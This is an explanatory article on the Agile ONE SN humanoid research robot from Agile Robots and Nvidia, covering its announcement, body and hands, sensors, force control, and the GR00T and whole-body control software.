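# Agile ONE SN: the research humanoid robot from Agile Robots and Nvidia

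## The October 2026 announcement and the companies behind it

The Agile ONE SN is a 1.4-metre humanoid research robot. Agile Robots, a robot maker in Munich, and Nvidia, the American company whose processors run most large AI models, announced it on 21 October 2026 at an Nvidia GTC developer conference in Berlin. They want to sell it to universities and corporate research laboratories, which would use it to gather data and test skills for later use in factories and warehouses. The robot is not yet on sale, but it is due to come with a built-in Nvidia computer and Nvidia's robot software ready to run.

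The Agile ONE SN was one part of a larger announcement. *NVIDIA expands Isaac robotics platform with new humanoid reference design* (Rojas, 2026) quotes the releases that both companies put out that day. Nvidia's release was mainly about Isaac, its collection of open software, AI models and simulation tools for robot developers. The additions to Isaac were datasets, a runtime (software that connects programs to a physical robot's sensors and motors), an updated framework for training robots, and a "reference humanoid", the Agile ONE SN. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive, said in Berlin that "the ChatGPT moment for robotics is fast approaching".

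In *GTC in Berlin* (Ciupek, 2026), Agile Robots chief executive Zhaopeng Chen calls the robot a full-stack humanoid with an open reference design. "Full-stack" means that the customer gets body, computer and software as one package. It is less clear how much of the design is open. Gasgoo's *Agile Robots and NVIDIA Unveil Agile ONE SN Humanoid Robot for Research* (2026) lists an open-source AI model, GR00T 1.7, and files that describe the robot's body to simulation programs. It lists no construction drawings for the motors or joints, so "open" seems to describe the software better than the hardware.

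After the conference, the robot was not yet in production or on sale. Chen told Reuters that production would begin by the end of the year (*Germany's Agile to make up to 2,000 humanoid robots with Nvidia*, 2026), and Agile Robots said sales would start in early 2027. Huang expected the robot in the first quarter of 2027, according to 杨 (2026) in *黄仁勋：与思灵机器人合作的人形机器人参考样机预计明年第一季度推出*, published by China's National Business Daily. On 5 December Rojas still gave early 2027 and did not mention a start of production. The link to Halos, Nvidia's set of safety hardware and software for robots, was also unfinished. Rojas described a "planned integration", while Gasgoo reported that Agile Robots was only "exploring" one.

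Press accounts differ somewhat on whom the robot is for. Reuters names universities and corporate laboratories as its market, and Agile Robots (2026), in a Chinese-language release of 3 November, also describes the ONE SN as a research robot. Rojas presents Berlin as the moment when Nvidia moved from academic laboratories to industrial partners. ABB, KUKA and other makers of factory robots did appear in the same announcement, but they use Isaac for their own robots. Stanford University and ETH Zurich, the two institutions mentioned most often, have shown interest, and Reuters calls them potential customers.

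Agile ONE is the company's full-size humanoid for industry. The ONE S is a smaller version, which Gasgoo also expects in early 2027. The ONE SN is a configuration of the ONE S that Agile Robots and Nvidia specified together, with dexterous hands, cameras and Nvidia's Jetson Thor computer. The N stands for Nvidia, according to Reuters. *英伟达扩展机器人平台，人形机器人参考平台计划明年初推出* (2026), a report on the Chinese portal ifeng (凤凰网), confirms that the SN uses the body of the ONE S.

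### Agile Robots

Chen and Peter Meusel founded Agile Robots as a spin-off of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), Germany's national research organisation for aviation and space. DLR's entry on the spin-off, *Agile Robots*, gives the founding year as 2017. Nearly every other source gives 2018, including heise's *Munich robotics company Agile Robots showcases its first humanoid robot*. The company also implied 2018 when it said in November 2025 that it had been founded seven years earlier.

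Both founders came from DLR. Chen studied at the robotics institute of the Harbin Institute of Technology in China, and at DLR he was deputy head of a laboratory in the Institute of Robotics and Mechatronics, according to *566亿人形机器人独角兽诞生！曝软银、英伟达投了哈工大学霸* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. HSG's *Founder Spotlight*, a friendly profile by an investment firm, adds that he worked at DLR on robots for space stations and for missions to other bodies in the solar system. By this account, he left because robotics on Earth was still a tiny business compared with cars and smartphones, which he attributed to robots' lack of intelligence.

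The company took from DLR above all a way of building arms and hands that register contact. DLR's entry lists robotic arms and hands, force-torque sensors, and artificial intelligence for vision among the key technologies. A force-torque sensor measures how hard something pushes or twists against a joint. An arm with such sensors can yield or stop when a person or a misplaced part is in the way, whereas a conventional factory arm keeps following its programmed path. Chen told Demaitre (2025), in *Agile Robots launches Agile ONE industrial humanoid*, that the company's five-fingered hand goes back to his doctoral work twelve years earlier. EconoTimes' *Agile Robots' Agile ONE SN Pairs Nvidia Tech With Two Wuji Hands* (2026) reports that the ONE SN instead uses hands from Wuji, a company in Shenzhen.

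Agile Robots sold robotic hands and arms before it had a humanoid. Its range includes the Agile Hand, the Diana 7 and FR3 arms, the Thor series of arms (unrelated to Nvidia's Jetson Thor), and wheeled vehicles that carry goods around a factory. In 2023 it bought Franka Emika, another Munich company, whose force-sensitive arms were already common in robotics laboratories. That purchase gave it the kind of customers it now hopes to reach with the ONE SN. It later agreed to take over large parts of Thyssenkrupp Automation Engineering in Europe and North America, Munich Startup reports.

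The company's figures about itself need some care because they differ between sources. Agile Robots' *Smart Robotics "Made in Bavaria"* (2025), released in June, reports more than 2,300 employees, revenue of 200 million euros and over 10,000 automation systems delivered. Five months later, Chen told Demaitre that the company had 2,500 employees and had installed more than 20,000 systems. Either deliveries doubled in less than half a year or the two numbers count different things. The growth claims also differ. The June release says revenue doubled every year for four years, which would be a sixteenfold rise, while Demaitre reports that it doubled over four years.

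Sources also disagree about where the company is headquartered. The June 2025 release announced the opening of a "global headquarters" in Munich's Sendling district, and Agile Robots (2026) again gave Munich as the headquarters when it announced a funding round in November. 智东西 describes two headquarters, in Beijing and Munich. The company is active in both countries. It has factories in Europe, China and India, and its November release about the ONE SN was datelined Munich, Berlin and Beijing.

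### The industrial Agile ONE

Agile Robots launched the full-size Agile ONE, its first humanoid, on 19 November 2025 (Agile Robots, 2025). The company designed it for factory work: moving material, picking and placing parts, loading machines, using tools and handling small objects. Its hands have sensors in the fingertips and force-torque sensors in every joint. Proximity sensors and a rear camera help it avoid people, and a display on its chest shows what it is doing.

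Chen described the robot's control system to Demaitre as three layers that work at different speeds. A slow layer plans a task step by step. A faster one handles single actions, such as grasping a part or opening a gate. The lowest layer runs at high frequency and controls the fine movements of the fingers. The training data come from remotely steered robots and work in the field, then from physical simulation, and finally from videos and images.

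Nvidia was already involved in the ONE. According to heise, Agile Robots trained the robot's AI model in an industrial computing centre that Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia set up in Germany with about 10,000 Nvidia processors. Chen told Demaitre that Nvidia provided the computing power, but "we believe that models have to be self-trained". The ONE SN departs from this approach because it comes with Nvidia's own GR00T model. This suits a research robot because GR00T is open, so laboratories can download, study and alter it.

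The industrial robot is further along than the small one. In the launch release, the company planned full production from early 2026 at a new site in Bavaria. Ciupek reports that people do the final assembly in Fürstenfeldbruck, near Munich, and in November 2026 the German news agency dpa wrote, in a caption to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Milliardenbewertung*, that the Agile ONE was now in series production. There is less evidence of how well the company's humanoids work in a customer's plant. 智东西 reports that in October Agile Robots, Audi, Dassault Systèmes and Nvidia started a trial at the Audi Production Lab to find out whether a mobile humanoid can pick parts and put them in order reliably enough for the plant in Ingolstadt. The outcome is still open. The same article gives durability figures from the company's website: a million repeated operations for each hand and an average of 8,000 hours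 without failure. A hand that had run day and night since the launch would only just have passed 8,000 hours by then, so the average must rest on tests of many hands, on earlier hands, or on calculation.

### What Nvidia supplies

Nvidia sells computers to robot makers, rather than finished robots, and gives away much of the software that runs on those computers. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robots*, an introduction for developers, describes three computers: one to train the AI model, one to simulate the robot and its surroundings, and one inside the robot. The Agile ONE SN's onboard computer is the Jetson Thor. The software includes Isaac Lab, for training in simulation; Isaac OS, the new runtime; and GR00T, a family of AI models that turn camera images and instructions into movement. In March 2026, Nvidia also presented new versions of Cosmos, a set of "world models" that generate artificial video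 and other sensor data for training, and named Figure, Agility, FANUC and Universal Robots among the companies that build on its technology (NVIDIA, 2026). Agile Robots is one of many customers, but its ties to Nvidia have been closer since November, when Nvidia joined its latest funding round.

Gasgoo reported in October that the ONE SN would ship with GR00T 1.7. Nvidia introduced GR00T 2 at a robotics conference in Austin on 9 November, nineteen days after the Berlin announcement (Docca, 2026, *Practice Makes Precise*). GR00T 1.7 therefore had a successor before anyone could buy the robot.

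### The basic concepts, with a cup

Most of the vocabulary of humanoid robotics describes some part of what has to happen after a person tells a robot to do something, such as pick up a cup from a table.

The robot needs joints that can bring its hand to the cup. A degree of freedom is one independent way a robot can move, usually one joint turning about one axis. An elbow that only bends has one. The hand's position takes three numbers to describe and its orientation takes three more, so an arm needs at least six degrees of freedom to put a hand in any position at any angle. With a seventh, as in the human arm, the elbow can swing aside to avoid a bottle while the hand stays on the cup.

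A policy is the program that chooses what the robot does next based on what it senses. Nowadays it is usually a trained neural network. In notation, it is a function π that gives an action *a* = π(*o*) for each observation *o*. Here the observation would include the camera images and the current joint angles, and the action might be a small movement of the hand towards the cup's handle. The program repeats this many times a second, so if someone pushes the cup aside, the next observation changes and so does the next action.

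GR00T is a family of vision-language-action models, which are policies that also take a written or spoken instruction. The same network can therefore pick up a cup or push the same cup away, depending on the instruction.

A legged robot can lose its balance when it reaches out. A full cup hardly matters, but if a 40-kilogram robot holds a 3-kilogram load half a metre in front of it, the combined centre of mass moves forward by about 3.5 centimetres, and the weight of the outstretched arm moves it further. The whole-body controller, the fast layer of software, converts the intended hand movement into commands for all the joints, including the legs and waist, so that the hand reaches its target without the robot falling over.

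A robot that learns on real cups breaks many of them, so developers do much of a policy's training in simulation. A program calculates how the robot, the table and the cup would move, and a computer can run thousands of attempts at once. In one simulation method for grasping, which NVIDIA described in September 2025, the virtual hand starts with simple tasks and the program gradually makes them harder. No simulation gets friction, weight and the give of a rubber fingertip exactly right, so a policy that lifts the simulated cup every time may drop the real one. Researchers call this loss of performance the sim-to-real gap.

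A general model's training data also does not cover a particular laboratory's cups or the exact proportions of its robot. Post-training is further training of such a model on data from one robot or one task. The laboratory's staff might steer the robot by hand through successful grasps, record them, and train the model further on the recordings. This needs far less data than training from scratch, because the model has already learned much about grasping from other data.

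If a second laboratory tries the same method and its robot drops the cup, nobody can easily tell whether the method or the equipment was at fault when the two robots have different hands, cameras and software. Agile Robots and Nvidia intend the ONE SN to be a reference platform, a robot with a fixed, published combination of hardware and software that many laboratories can use as a common starting point. It will compete with another reference humanoid, which Nvidia announced in June with the Chinese maker Unitree (NVIDIA, 2026), and two laboratories will share a starting point only if they buy the same model.

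## The robot's body, hands and sensors

The ONE SN's body predates the robot's October announcement. According to Agile Robots' *Humanoid Agile ONE embodies Physical AI at Hannover Messe 2026*, the company brought the ONE S, a smaller humanoid mainly for research and development, to that trade fair in April. The figures for the robot come from Agile Robots and Nvidia, mostly through the press, and no independent measurements have appeared.

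The robot is 1.4 metres tall, about the height of a ten-year-old child. Reuters reports that the small size makes it easier and safer for researchers to handle. Neither company has published the length of its arms, but if its proportions are roughly human, its shoulders are about 1.15 metres above the floor and its arms are a little over 0.6 metres long. It could then work at an ordinary table or laboratory bench but could not reach the upper shelves of a warehouse rack.

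The body has 31 degrees of freedom, but the published specifications do not break this number down by limb. A common layout for humanoids has six joints in each leg and seven in each arm, which would leave five for the waist and neck. A joint or two in the neck would let the robot keep its head camera pointed at its hands. The model files that come with the robot should show the actual layout.

Each hand adds 20 degrees of freedom to the body's 31, which gives a total of 71, the same number that Agile Robots gives, according to EconoTimes. More than half of the robot's joints are in its hands. Nvidia's reference humanoid of June 2026, a Unitree H2 Plus with hands from the company Sharpa, also has 31 degrees of freedom in the body, but it is much larger. Huang said it was six feet tall and weighed 150 pounds (1.83 metres and 68 kilograms), according to China Daily's *Nvidia to partner with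 Unitree Robotics on robotics system* (2026). He also said each Sharpa hand has 25 degrees of freedom, but Nvidia's total of 75 matches Sharpa's figure of 22 instead (31 + 2 × 22).

### Three published weights

Published weights for the robot range from 34 to 43 kilograms. Reuters gives a single figure of about 34 kilograms for both the ONE S and the ONE SN. 凤凰网 gives 40 kilograms, in a sentence that seems to describe the ONE S body. *英伟达升级 Isaac 机器人平台，联合思灵推出人形参考平台 Agile ONE SN* (杨, 2026) also gives 40 kilograms, but as the weight of the complete machine. Gasgoo gives 43 kilograms for the ONE SN. None of these reports explains the difference.

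The SN's hands are too light to account for the gap between 34 and 40 kilograms. Humanoid.Guide's *WUJI HAND 2*, an entry in an online catalogue, gives 0.6 kilograms for one hand in one row and 0.9 kilograms in another (perhaps with packaging), so a pair weighs between 1.2 and 1.8 kilograms, less than a third of the gap. If the hands and onboard computer make the SN heavier than a plain ONE S by that much, the computer, cameras and mounts would have to supply more than 4 kilograms. The hands fit the gap between 40 and 43 kilograms better, since 40 kilograms could be the body alone and 43 the body with its hands and computer. The 34 kilograms might then belong to an earlier prototype or to a robot without its battery, but neither company has said so.

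For a laboratory, the discrepancy matters most in simulation. If one of the other figures is right, a balance policy trained on a 34-kilogram body would be running on a physical robot 18 to 26 per cent heavier. Buyers would benefit from weighing the robot and comparing the result with its model files.

### Joint torque and the 3-kilogram limit

Gasgoo reports that the ONE SN's joints produce "up to" 140 newton-metres of torque, or turning force. One newton-metre is the torque produced by one newton pushing at the end of a one-metre lever. The words "up to" suggest that the figure is for the strongest joint, probably a hip or knee. Neither Agile Robots nor Nvidia has said which joint it is or how long it can sustain that torque.

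A torque of 140 newton-metres is reasonable for a leg joint. When a 40-kilogram robot stands on one bent leg and its weight acts 0.2 metres behind the knee, the knee must supply roughly 40 × 9.81 × 0.2, or 78 newton-metres. That leaves about 62 newton-metres for climbing a step or recovering its balance after a push.

The arms have a stated limit of 3 kilograms each. The shoulder works hardest when the arm points straight out to the front or side. For a load of mass *m* at a horizontal distance *r*, the static torque is

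τ = *m* × *g* × *r* = 3 × 9.81 × 0.5 ≈ 15 newton-metres,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The arm has to carry itself as well. If it weighed 3 kilograms, with its centre of mass 0.25 metres from the shoulder, it would add about 7 newton-metres, and a 0.6-kilogram hand at the end would add another 3. Accelerating the load upwards at 5 metres per second squared would take 7.5 more. The total comes to about 33 newton-metres, of which less than half is for holding the load still.

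By the same calculation, a weightless arm on a shoulder with the full 140 newton-metres could hold 28 kilograms at half a metre, so something else must set the 3-kilogram limit. The arm motors may be much smaller than the leg motors, or the wrist may be the weak point. Heat may also limit the load, because an electric motor draws current and warms up even while it holds a load still. Balance also plays a part in a robot this light.

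It is also unclear whether the 3 kilograms include the hand. Makers of industrial arms usually count everything beyond the last joint as load, including the gripper, which would leave about 2.4 kilograms for the object. Su Guanlong, who is responsible for products at the Chinese hand maker 曦诺未来, says in *直击WRC2026｜灵巧手新品密集发布，传递出什么信号？* (靖, 2026) that a heavy hand leaves less of the arm's load capacity for the object.

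A full two-litre bottle, a laptop, most hand tools and many cordless drills are within the limit. A car battery, a crate of drinks or a full bin of metal parts is far too heavy. The robot might lift 6 kilograms with both arms, but less if the object is wide or lopsided. No source gives a two-armed limit.

The industrial Agile ONE is in a different load class. Humanoid.Guide's *Agile One* lists a load of around 20 kilograms but doesn't specify whether that is for one arm or two, and it marks the entry "not verified". For comparison, the Beijing Humanoid–HUST team won the first humanoid weightlifting title in August 2026 by lifting 16 kilograms, according to TechNode's *Chinese humanoid robot team wins first weightlifting title after lifting 16kg* (2026). The right-hand column below comes from Humanoid.Guide.

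| | Agile ONE SN | Industrial Agile ONE |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 1.4 m | 1.74 m |
| Weight | 34, 40 or 43 kg, depending on the source | 69 kg |
| Load | 3 kg per arm | about 20 kg |
| Joints per hand | 20 | 21 |
| Walking speed | unpublished | 2 m/s |
| Time per battery charge | unpublished | 3 hours |

This gap limits one of the robot's selling points. Agile Robots says developers can carry skills from the ONE SN over to the full-size ONE, EconoTimes reports. Developers could use an empty box to practise the movement for a 10-kilogram one, but they would still have to test on the larger robot how the real weight affects its arms and balance. The hands also differ, since the ONE uses Agile Robots' own.

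### Cameras, lidar and the inertial sensor

The head carries an RGB-D camera, which records a colour image and the distance to each point in it. The robot can use these distances to locate a cup in three dimensions. As the hand approaches the cup, the fingers and forearm start to block the head camera's view, but the wrist cameras have a close view of the cup and can follow the last few centimetres of the grasp.

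A lidar emits laser light and calculates distances from its reflection. It gives the robot a three-dimensional outline of the room, even in the dark, for finding its position and avoiding furniture, although glass and polished metal often cause errors. The inertial measurement unit measures acceleration and rotation. It matters most for balance, because a pushed robot must detect within milliseconds that it is tipping, and camera images arrive too slowly for that. The onboard Jetson Thor processes all these data, and the robot can also send them to other computers over Wi-Fi 7.

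Gasgoo and 凤凰网 name the types of sensor but give no resolution, frame rate, field of view or lidar range. They also list no torque sensors for the arm joints, which is surprising because Agile Robots made its name with force-sensitive arms. The robot may still have them. If it doesn't, it would have to detect contact through changes in motor current, where friction in the gears hides small forces. A laboratory that wants the robot to lean on a door or guide a person's arm should ask about this before ordering.

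### The WUJI hands

The robot's two hands are five-fingered WUJI Hand 2 units. Each has 20 independently moving joints, the same total as the first-generation Wuji hand, which had four in every finger. This suggests that the new hand also has four per finger.

Many robot hands have fewer motors than joints. *Transferring Contact, Not Just Motion* (2026), a paper on transferring grasping skills between different robot hands, compares a Wuji hand with an Inspire hand that has 12 joints but only six independent movements, because mechanical couplings make some joints follow others. A hand with coupled joints can close around a bottle, but turning a screw between thumb and forefinger is harder because the fingertips have to move along precise paths while keeping up their pressure. Independent joints make this possible, but the policy then has to control 20 motors per hand.

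The second generation seems to differ from the first mainly in how it handles contact. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that the first Wuji hand worked under position control, had no touch sensors, and had self-locking joints, which stay put when something pushes against them. Humanoid.Guide describes the joints of the Hand 2 as back-drivable, so a push on the fingertip turns the motor, which can then register the push and give way. The drawback is that a back-drivable finger generally needs current for as long as it grips, while a self-locking one can hold an object with little or no power, and 靖 reports that heat is still an obstacle for hands with a motor in every joint.

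Hand maker Wuji Technology's *wuji-description*, a public collection of simulation models last updated on 18 November 2026, contains two revisions of the hand. Hand 2.2 is Hand 2.1 with one touch-sensitive pad added to each fingertip. Nvidia lists touch sensing for the ONE SN's hands, which suggests Hand 2.2, but the reports mention only a "WUJI Hand 2". Hand 2.2 has no pads on the palm or the lower parts of the fingers, so the palm would not detect a hammer handle slipping against it. The loading instructions for both revisions are still marked as beta.

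The hand's strength figures are uncertain. Humanoid.Guide gives 10 kilograms for the Hand 2, well above what the arm can lift. For the first generation, MYBOTSHOP's *Wuji Robotic Hand*, a reseller's page, gives a fingertip force of more than 15 newtons and a two-finger pinch grip of 5 kilograms, which are hard to reconcile. If thumb and finger each press with 15 newtons and the coefficient of friction is 0.5, friction can hold 2 × 0.5 × 15 = 15 newtons, or about 1.5 kilograms. Holding 5 kilograms would require a coefficient of 1.6, which only very grippy rubber reaches, or a much stronger push.

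Outside researchers have used a Wuji hand on a humanoid. For the paper *Transferring Contact, Not Just Motion*, they mounted one on a Unitree G1 and gave it ten lifting tasks, six with hard objects such as tongs and a marker pen, and four with soft or fragile ones, including brioche buns and an egg. For each hand in the comparison, they recorded 50 demonstrations by a person wearing motion-tracking gloves. A laboratory might run similar experiments with the ONE SN. But the paper lists the hand only as "Wuji", so it may be the older model rather than the Hand 2. The researchers were also testing a training method, and no one has published an independent measurement of how accurately the Hand 2 controls force.

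### Force control and position control

Under position control, a joint receives a target angle, and the controller drives the motor until the measured angle matches it. This works well in free air but can go wrong at a surface, because distance estimates from cameras can be wrong. If the target lies one millimetre inside a hard object, the fingertip stops at the surface, but the motor keeps pushing because the joint has not reached its target angle. If the finger and object together behave like a spring with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, that one-millimetre error produces a force of 10 newtons, about the weight of one kilogram.

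Under force control, the controller closes or opens the finger until the measured force matches a target, say 2 newtons. An error of a millimetre in the object's position hardly matters, since the finger travels a millimetre more or less. But under pure force control, a finger with nothing to push against speeds up until it hits something.

Robots therefore usually combine the two. Raibert and Craig proposed hybrid position/force control in 1981. A hand that wipes a table under this scheme follows a set path along the surface, while it presses down with a set force. In 1985 Hogan described impedance control, which makes a joint behave like an adjustable spring with a damper. *ReForce* (2026), a recent paper on robot hands and force, cites both. Humanoid.Guide lists "MIT force-position hybrid control" for the Hand 2, and *Physical AI* uses the label "MIT" for a form of impedance control. In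 such a scheme the motor torque is typically

τ = *k* (*q*ₜ − *q*) − *d* *v* + τ₀,

where *q*ₜ is the target angle, *q* the actual angle, *v* the speed of the joint, *k* the stiffness, *d* the damping and τ₀ an extra torque that the software can add. A high *k* gives something close to position control. With *k* and *d* at zero, only the chosen torque remains. A soft setting in between, equivalent to 500 newtons per metre at the fingertip, would turn the one-millimetre error into a push of about half a newton.

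Contact tasks depend on this softness. A plug fits into its socket with a fraction of a millimetre to spare, often less than the camera's error. A compliant hand lets the rim of the socket guide the plug in, where a stiff hand would jam it against the rim.

The hands' force controller runs at 1 kHz, so it measures and corrects the force a thousand times a second. A finger closing at 0.1 metres per second moves 0.1 millimetres between corrections, and against the hard object described above, the force rises by 1 newton in that time. At 30 corrections a second, a common frame rate for a camera, the finger would move 3.3 millimetres between corrections and the force could in theory rise by 33 newtons. The fast loop therefore has to run close to the motors, regardless of what the AI model commands.

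A high data rate does not guarantee fine control. The first Wuji hand already exchanged data with its 20 joints at 1 kHz, according to *Physical AI*, but it had no force control. Touch sensors can also be much slower than joints. The same survey lists 500 Hz for the joints of Sharpa's hand but only 30 Hz, with a 50-millisecond delay, for touch data processed on the hand. No source gives the corresponding rate for the Hand 2's pads. If they are similarly slow, the 1 kHz loop must rely on measurements from the motors, and the pads would inform slower decisions, such as whether to grip a slipping cup more tightly.

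### Unpublished figures

The published specifications for the ONE SN do not give its battery life. The 3 hours listed for the industrial ONE are a poor guide because the figure is unverified and that robot is larger. 智东西 reports that Chen has named battery life and weight distribution among the remaining challenges for humanoids. Battery life determines how often a laboratory must stop collecting data to charge the robot, unless it can run from a cable, which the specifications do not mention either.

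The specifications also omit walking speed and do not cover stairs or uneven ground. heise reports a company figure of 2 metres per second for the industrial ONE, which has longer legs.

They also do not give the accuracy of the joints. An error of 0.1 degrees in the shoulder shifts a hand half a metre away by 0.9 millimetres, and errors in the elbow and wrist can add to it. Cameras can correct some of this error during a grasp, but accuracy still matters to anyone who wants to repeat a movement exactly or compare results between two robots of the same model.

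Durability may be the most expensive unknown. Agile Robots claims a million cycles for its own hand, but the ONE SN uses Wuji's. Honda gives fuller data for its multi-fingered hand, which can press with 50 newtons for up to 150 seconds and has completed more than 450,000 test cycles, 24,000 of them while lifting a 5-kilogram weight. At the World Robot Conference in August 2026, hand makers told 靖 that long-term reliability was still an industry-wide problem, and 曦诺未来 reported just over 100,000 cycles in a test still under way. A laboratory that records one grasp every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would reach 100,000 cycles in 35 working days.

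## How the robot turns camera images and instructions into movement

If a researcher tells the Agile ONE SN to put a red cup on a tray, GR00T, Nvidia's vision-language-action model, combines the instruction with the current camera images and outputs movements for the next fraction of a second. A whole-body controller converts these into target joint angles and adds the leg and waist movements needed to keep the robot upright. Controllers in the joints then drive the motors towards those angles. While the arm moves, GR00T processes the next images.

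Agile Robots has not published how it connects these parts in the ONE SN. Nvidia's technical papers describe the software in detail, but running on other robots, mainly the Fourier GR-1 and Unitree G1 humanoids.

### What GR00T does with the images and the words

Nvidia's paper on the first version, *GR00T N1* (2025), describes one network with two parts. A vision-language part interprets the scene and the instruction, and an action part generates the movement. N1 has 2.2 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and 1.34 billion of them are in the vision-language part. Nvidia calls the vision-language part System 2 and the action part System 1, after Daniel Kahneman's terms for slow and fast thinking. The parts are less independent than these names suggest, because Nvidia trained them together and the action part works directly from numbers computed inside the vision-language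 part, without a written plan.

The vision-language part of N1 is Eagle-2, a model already trained on images and text from the internet. It shrinks each camera image to 224 × 224 pixels and converts it into 64 tokens, which are lists of numbers that each describe part of the picture. The words of the instruction also become tokens. The language model inside Eagle-2 relates the image and text tokens, so that the word "red" affects how it represents the red cup. N1 uses the output of the language model's twelfth layer instead of its last one, because Nvidia found that this made the model faster and the robot more successful. Perhaps the last layers mostly help choose the next word, which the robot doesn't need.

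A picture of 224 × 224 pixels is coarse. If the head camera has a 70-degree field of view and the cup is 0.6 metres away, the picture covers 84 centimetres and each pixel covers about 4 millimetres. A handle one centimetre thick is less than three pixels wide. This resolution is enough to find the cup but hardly enough to place a finger. From a wrist camera 10 centimetres away, a pixel covers 0.6 millimetres, so it helps that N1 accepts several images at once. Later versions of GR00T may use sharper images.

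The action part also needs the current joint angles. Because robots differ in their number of joints, N1 has two small networks for each type of robot. One converts the robot's joint readings into a common format, and the other converts the result back into movements for that robot. The ONE SN, which has 71 joints, needs its own trained pair.

N1 outputs movements in groups of 16, called action chunks. At the paper's rate of 120 movements per second, each chunk covers 133 milliseconds. If GR00T controlled every joint of the ONE SN directly, each chunk would contain 16 × 71 = 1,136 numbers.

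### Generating a movement from noise

A robot can usually reach a cup in more than one good way. If half of the demonstrations pass a bottle on the left and half on the right, a network that learns the average will steer the hand into the bottle. GR00T avoids this with flow matching, which starts from random numbers and shifts them in small steps until they form a movement like those in the demonstrations.

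For training, the program takes a demonstrated chunk *A*, a set of random numbers ε of the same size from a normal distribution, and a number τ between 0 and 1. (This τ has nothing to do with the torque in the previous section.) It mixes them:

*A*^τ = τ*A* + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstration. As τ rises, the mixture travels from one to the other in a straight line, with the constant velocity *A* − ε. The network has to predict this velocity from the mixture alone, without being shown *A* or ε. Its loss, the error that training reduces, is

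*L*(θ) = E[ ‖*V*_θ(φ, *A*^τ, *q*) − (*A* − ε)‖² ].

*V*_θ is the action part, with parameters θ. φ is the set of tokens from the vision-language part, and *q* is the robot's joint state. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared errors over all the numbers in the chunk, and E is the average over many demonstrations, noise samples and values of τ. The published formula gives the target the opposite sign, ε − *A*, which conflicts with the paper's rule for generating movements. Nvidia draws τ from a distribution that favours small values, so about 65 per cent of the training examples are more noise than movement.

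To generate a movement, GR00T starts with noise and repeats

*A*^(τ+1/*K*) = *A*^τ + (1/*K*) *V*_θ(φ, *A*^τ, *q*),

where *K* is the number of steps. Nvidia found that four were enough on all the robots it tried.

If the demonstrated angle for a single joint is 0.8 radians and the noise is −0.4, the velocity is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. Each of the four steps adds 0.3, so the value goes from −0.4 through −0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 to 0.8. With the sign printed in the paper, the value would end at −1.6.

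When the robot works on its own, it has no demonstration to aim for, so the network predicts the average velocity of all the demonstrations that fit the current mixture. In the bottle example, −1 stands for passing the bottle on the left and +1 for passing it on the right, with equal numbers of demonstrations of each. A perfectly trained network that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.375, 0.305, 0.425 and finally 1.0. It drifts towards the middle at first, but its small initial lean to the right then takes it to +1. A start at −0.5 ends at −1 in the same way. The noise therefore determines which side the hand passes on, and the hand misses the bottle.

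### From N1 to GR00T 2

N1 appeared in March 2025 and is now several versions old. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.5* (2025), published that June, reports that N1.5 kept the basic design and outperformed N1 in simulation and on a physical GR-1, especially in following spoken or written instructions. N1.6 followed later in 2025.

For N1.7, which press reports often call GR00T 1.7, Nvidia added large amounts of video that people had recorded with cameras on their heads and wrists while sensors tracked their hands. Nvidia reports that increasing this video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours more than doubled average task completion, and that the model can control hands with 22 degrees of freedom. The ONE SN's hands have 20. According to GamesBeat's *Nvidia and robotics leaders take physical AI to the real world*, N1.7 first came out in early access, with a commercial licence, at the same event where Huang previewed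 its successor, GR00T N2.

That successor, now called GR00T 2, is a world action model, which predicts how the robot should move and what its cameras will see next. A single network generates both predictions, as 易 (2026) explains in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* on the Chinese business site 虎嗅. When the robot lowers the cup onto the tray, GR00T 2 predicts the path of the hand and how the cup will tilt when its edge touches down.

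Nvidia's *Beyond VLAs* describes the change as replacing the vision-language model with a video model, which has learned from video how objects usually move. The main practical gain is in training data. A video of a person washing up contains no joint commands for a robot, but it shows what happens next, so a network that predicts images can learn from it. 易 reports that Nvidia trained GR00T 2 on about 403,000 hours of first-person human video and only 23,500 hours of recordings of remotely steered robots.

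World action models can judge depth poorly because ordinary video is flat. NVIDIA's *What Is a World Action Model?* warns that robots may reach too far or not far enough even when the predicted images look right. The ONE SN's head camera measures depth, which would help only if the model uses it. The same page says that the models still need fine-tuning for a new type of robot.

Only Gasgoo names 1.7 as the version for the ONE SN. 凤凰网 and 杨 mention 1.7 only in connection with Nvidia's training workflows, and all three reports predate GR00T 2. According to *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre* (Maldonado, 2026), Nvidia planned to release GR00T 2's weights (the trained parameters needed to run it) in December but had not stated a licence by mid-November. On 1 December, Nvidia again described GR00T 2 as open. The robot could therefore ship with GR00T 2 in early 2027,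 although neither company has announced this.

### Keeping the robot upright

The press accounts do not name the ONE SN's whole-body controller. Nvidia's best-documented whole-body controller is SONIC, which Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested on the Unitree G1.

Engineers have usually trained humanoids by reinforcement learning, in which a simulated robot tries movements and receives a numerical reward for good ones. They had to write a new reward for each skill, because a reward for walking is of little use for getting up off the floor. Luo and colleagues instead gave the robot a single task, copying recorded human movements. Every recorded frame contains a target pose, so the same reward works for walking, crawling and dancing.

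The researchers started with about 700 hours of motion capture and adapted the human movements to the G1's proportions. They then removed movements the robot could not perform, such as climbing stairs and sitting on chairs. That left 611 hours, or more than 100 million frames at 50 frames per second. Training took seven days on 128 processors.

The training maximises the expected value of

*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + … ,

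where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Each reward has a part for matching the positions and speeds of the recorded body and a penalty for jerky or unstable movement. The controller receives the target movement and the last ten readings of the joint angles, joint speeds, body rotation and direction of gravity, along with its own previous outputs. It produces a target angle for each joint. A motor controller then turns this angle into torque with the spring-and-damper formula that the hands also use.

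SONIC receives no camera images, so it cannot detect a cable on the floor, though it can recover from a push because it senses the body tilting. GR00T, or another program with access to the cameras, would have to steer the robot around the cable.

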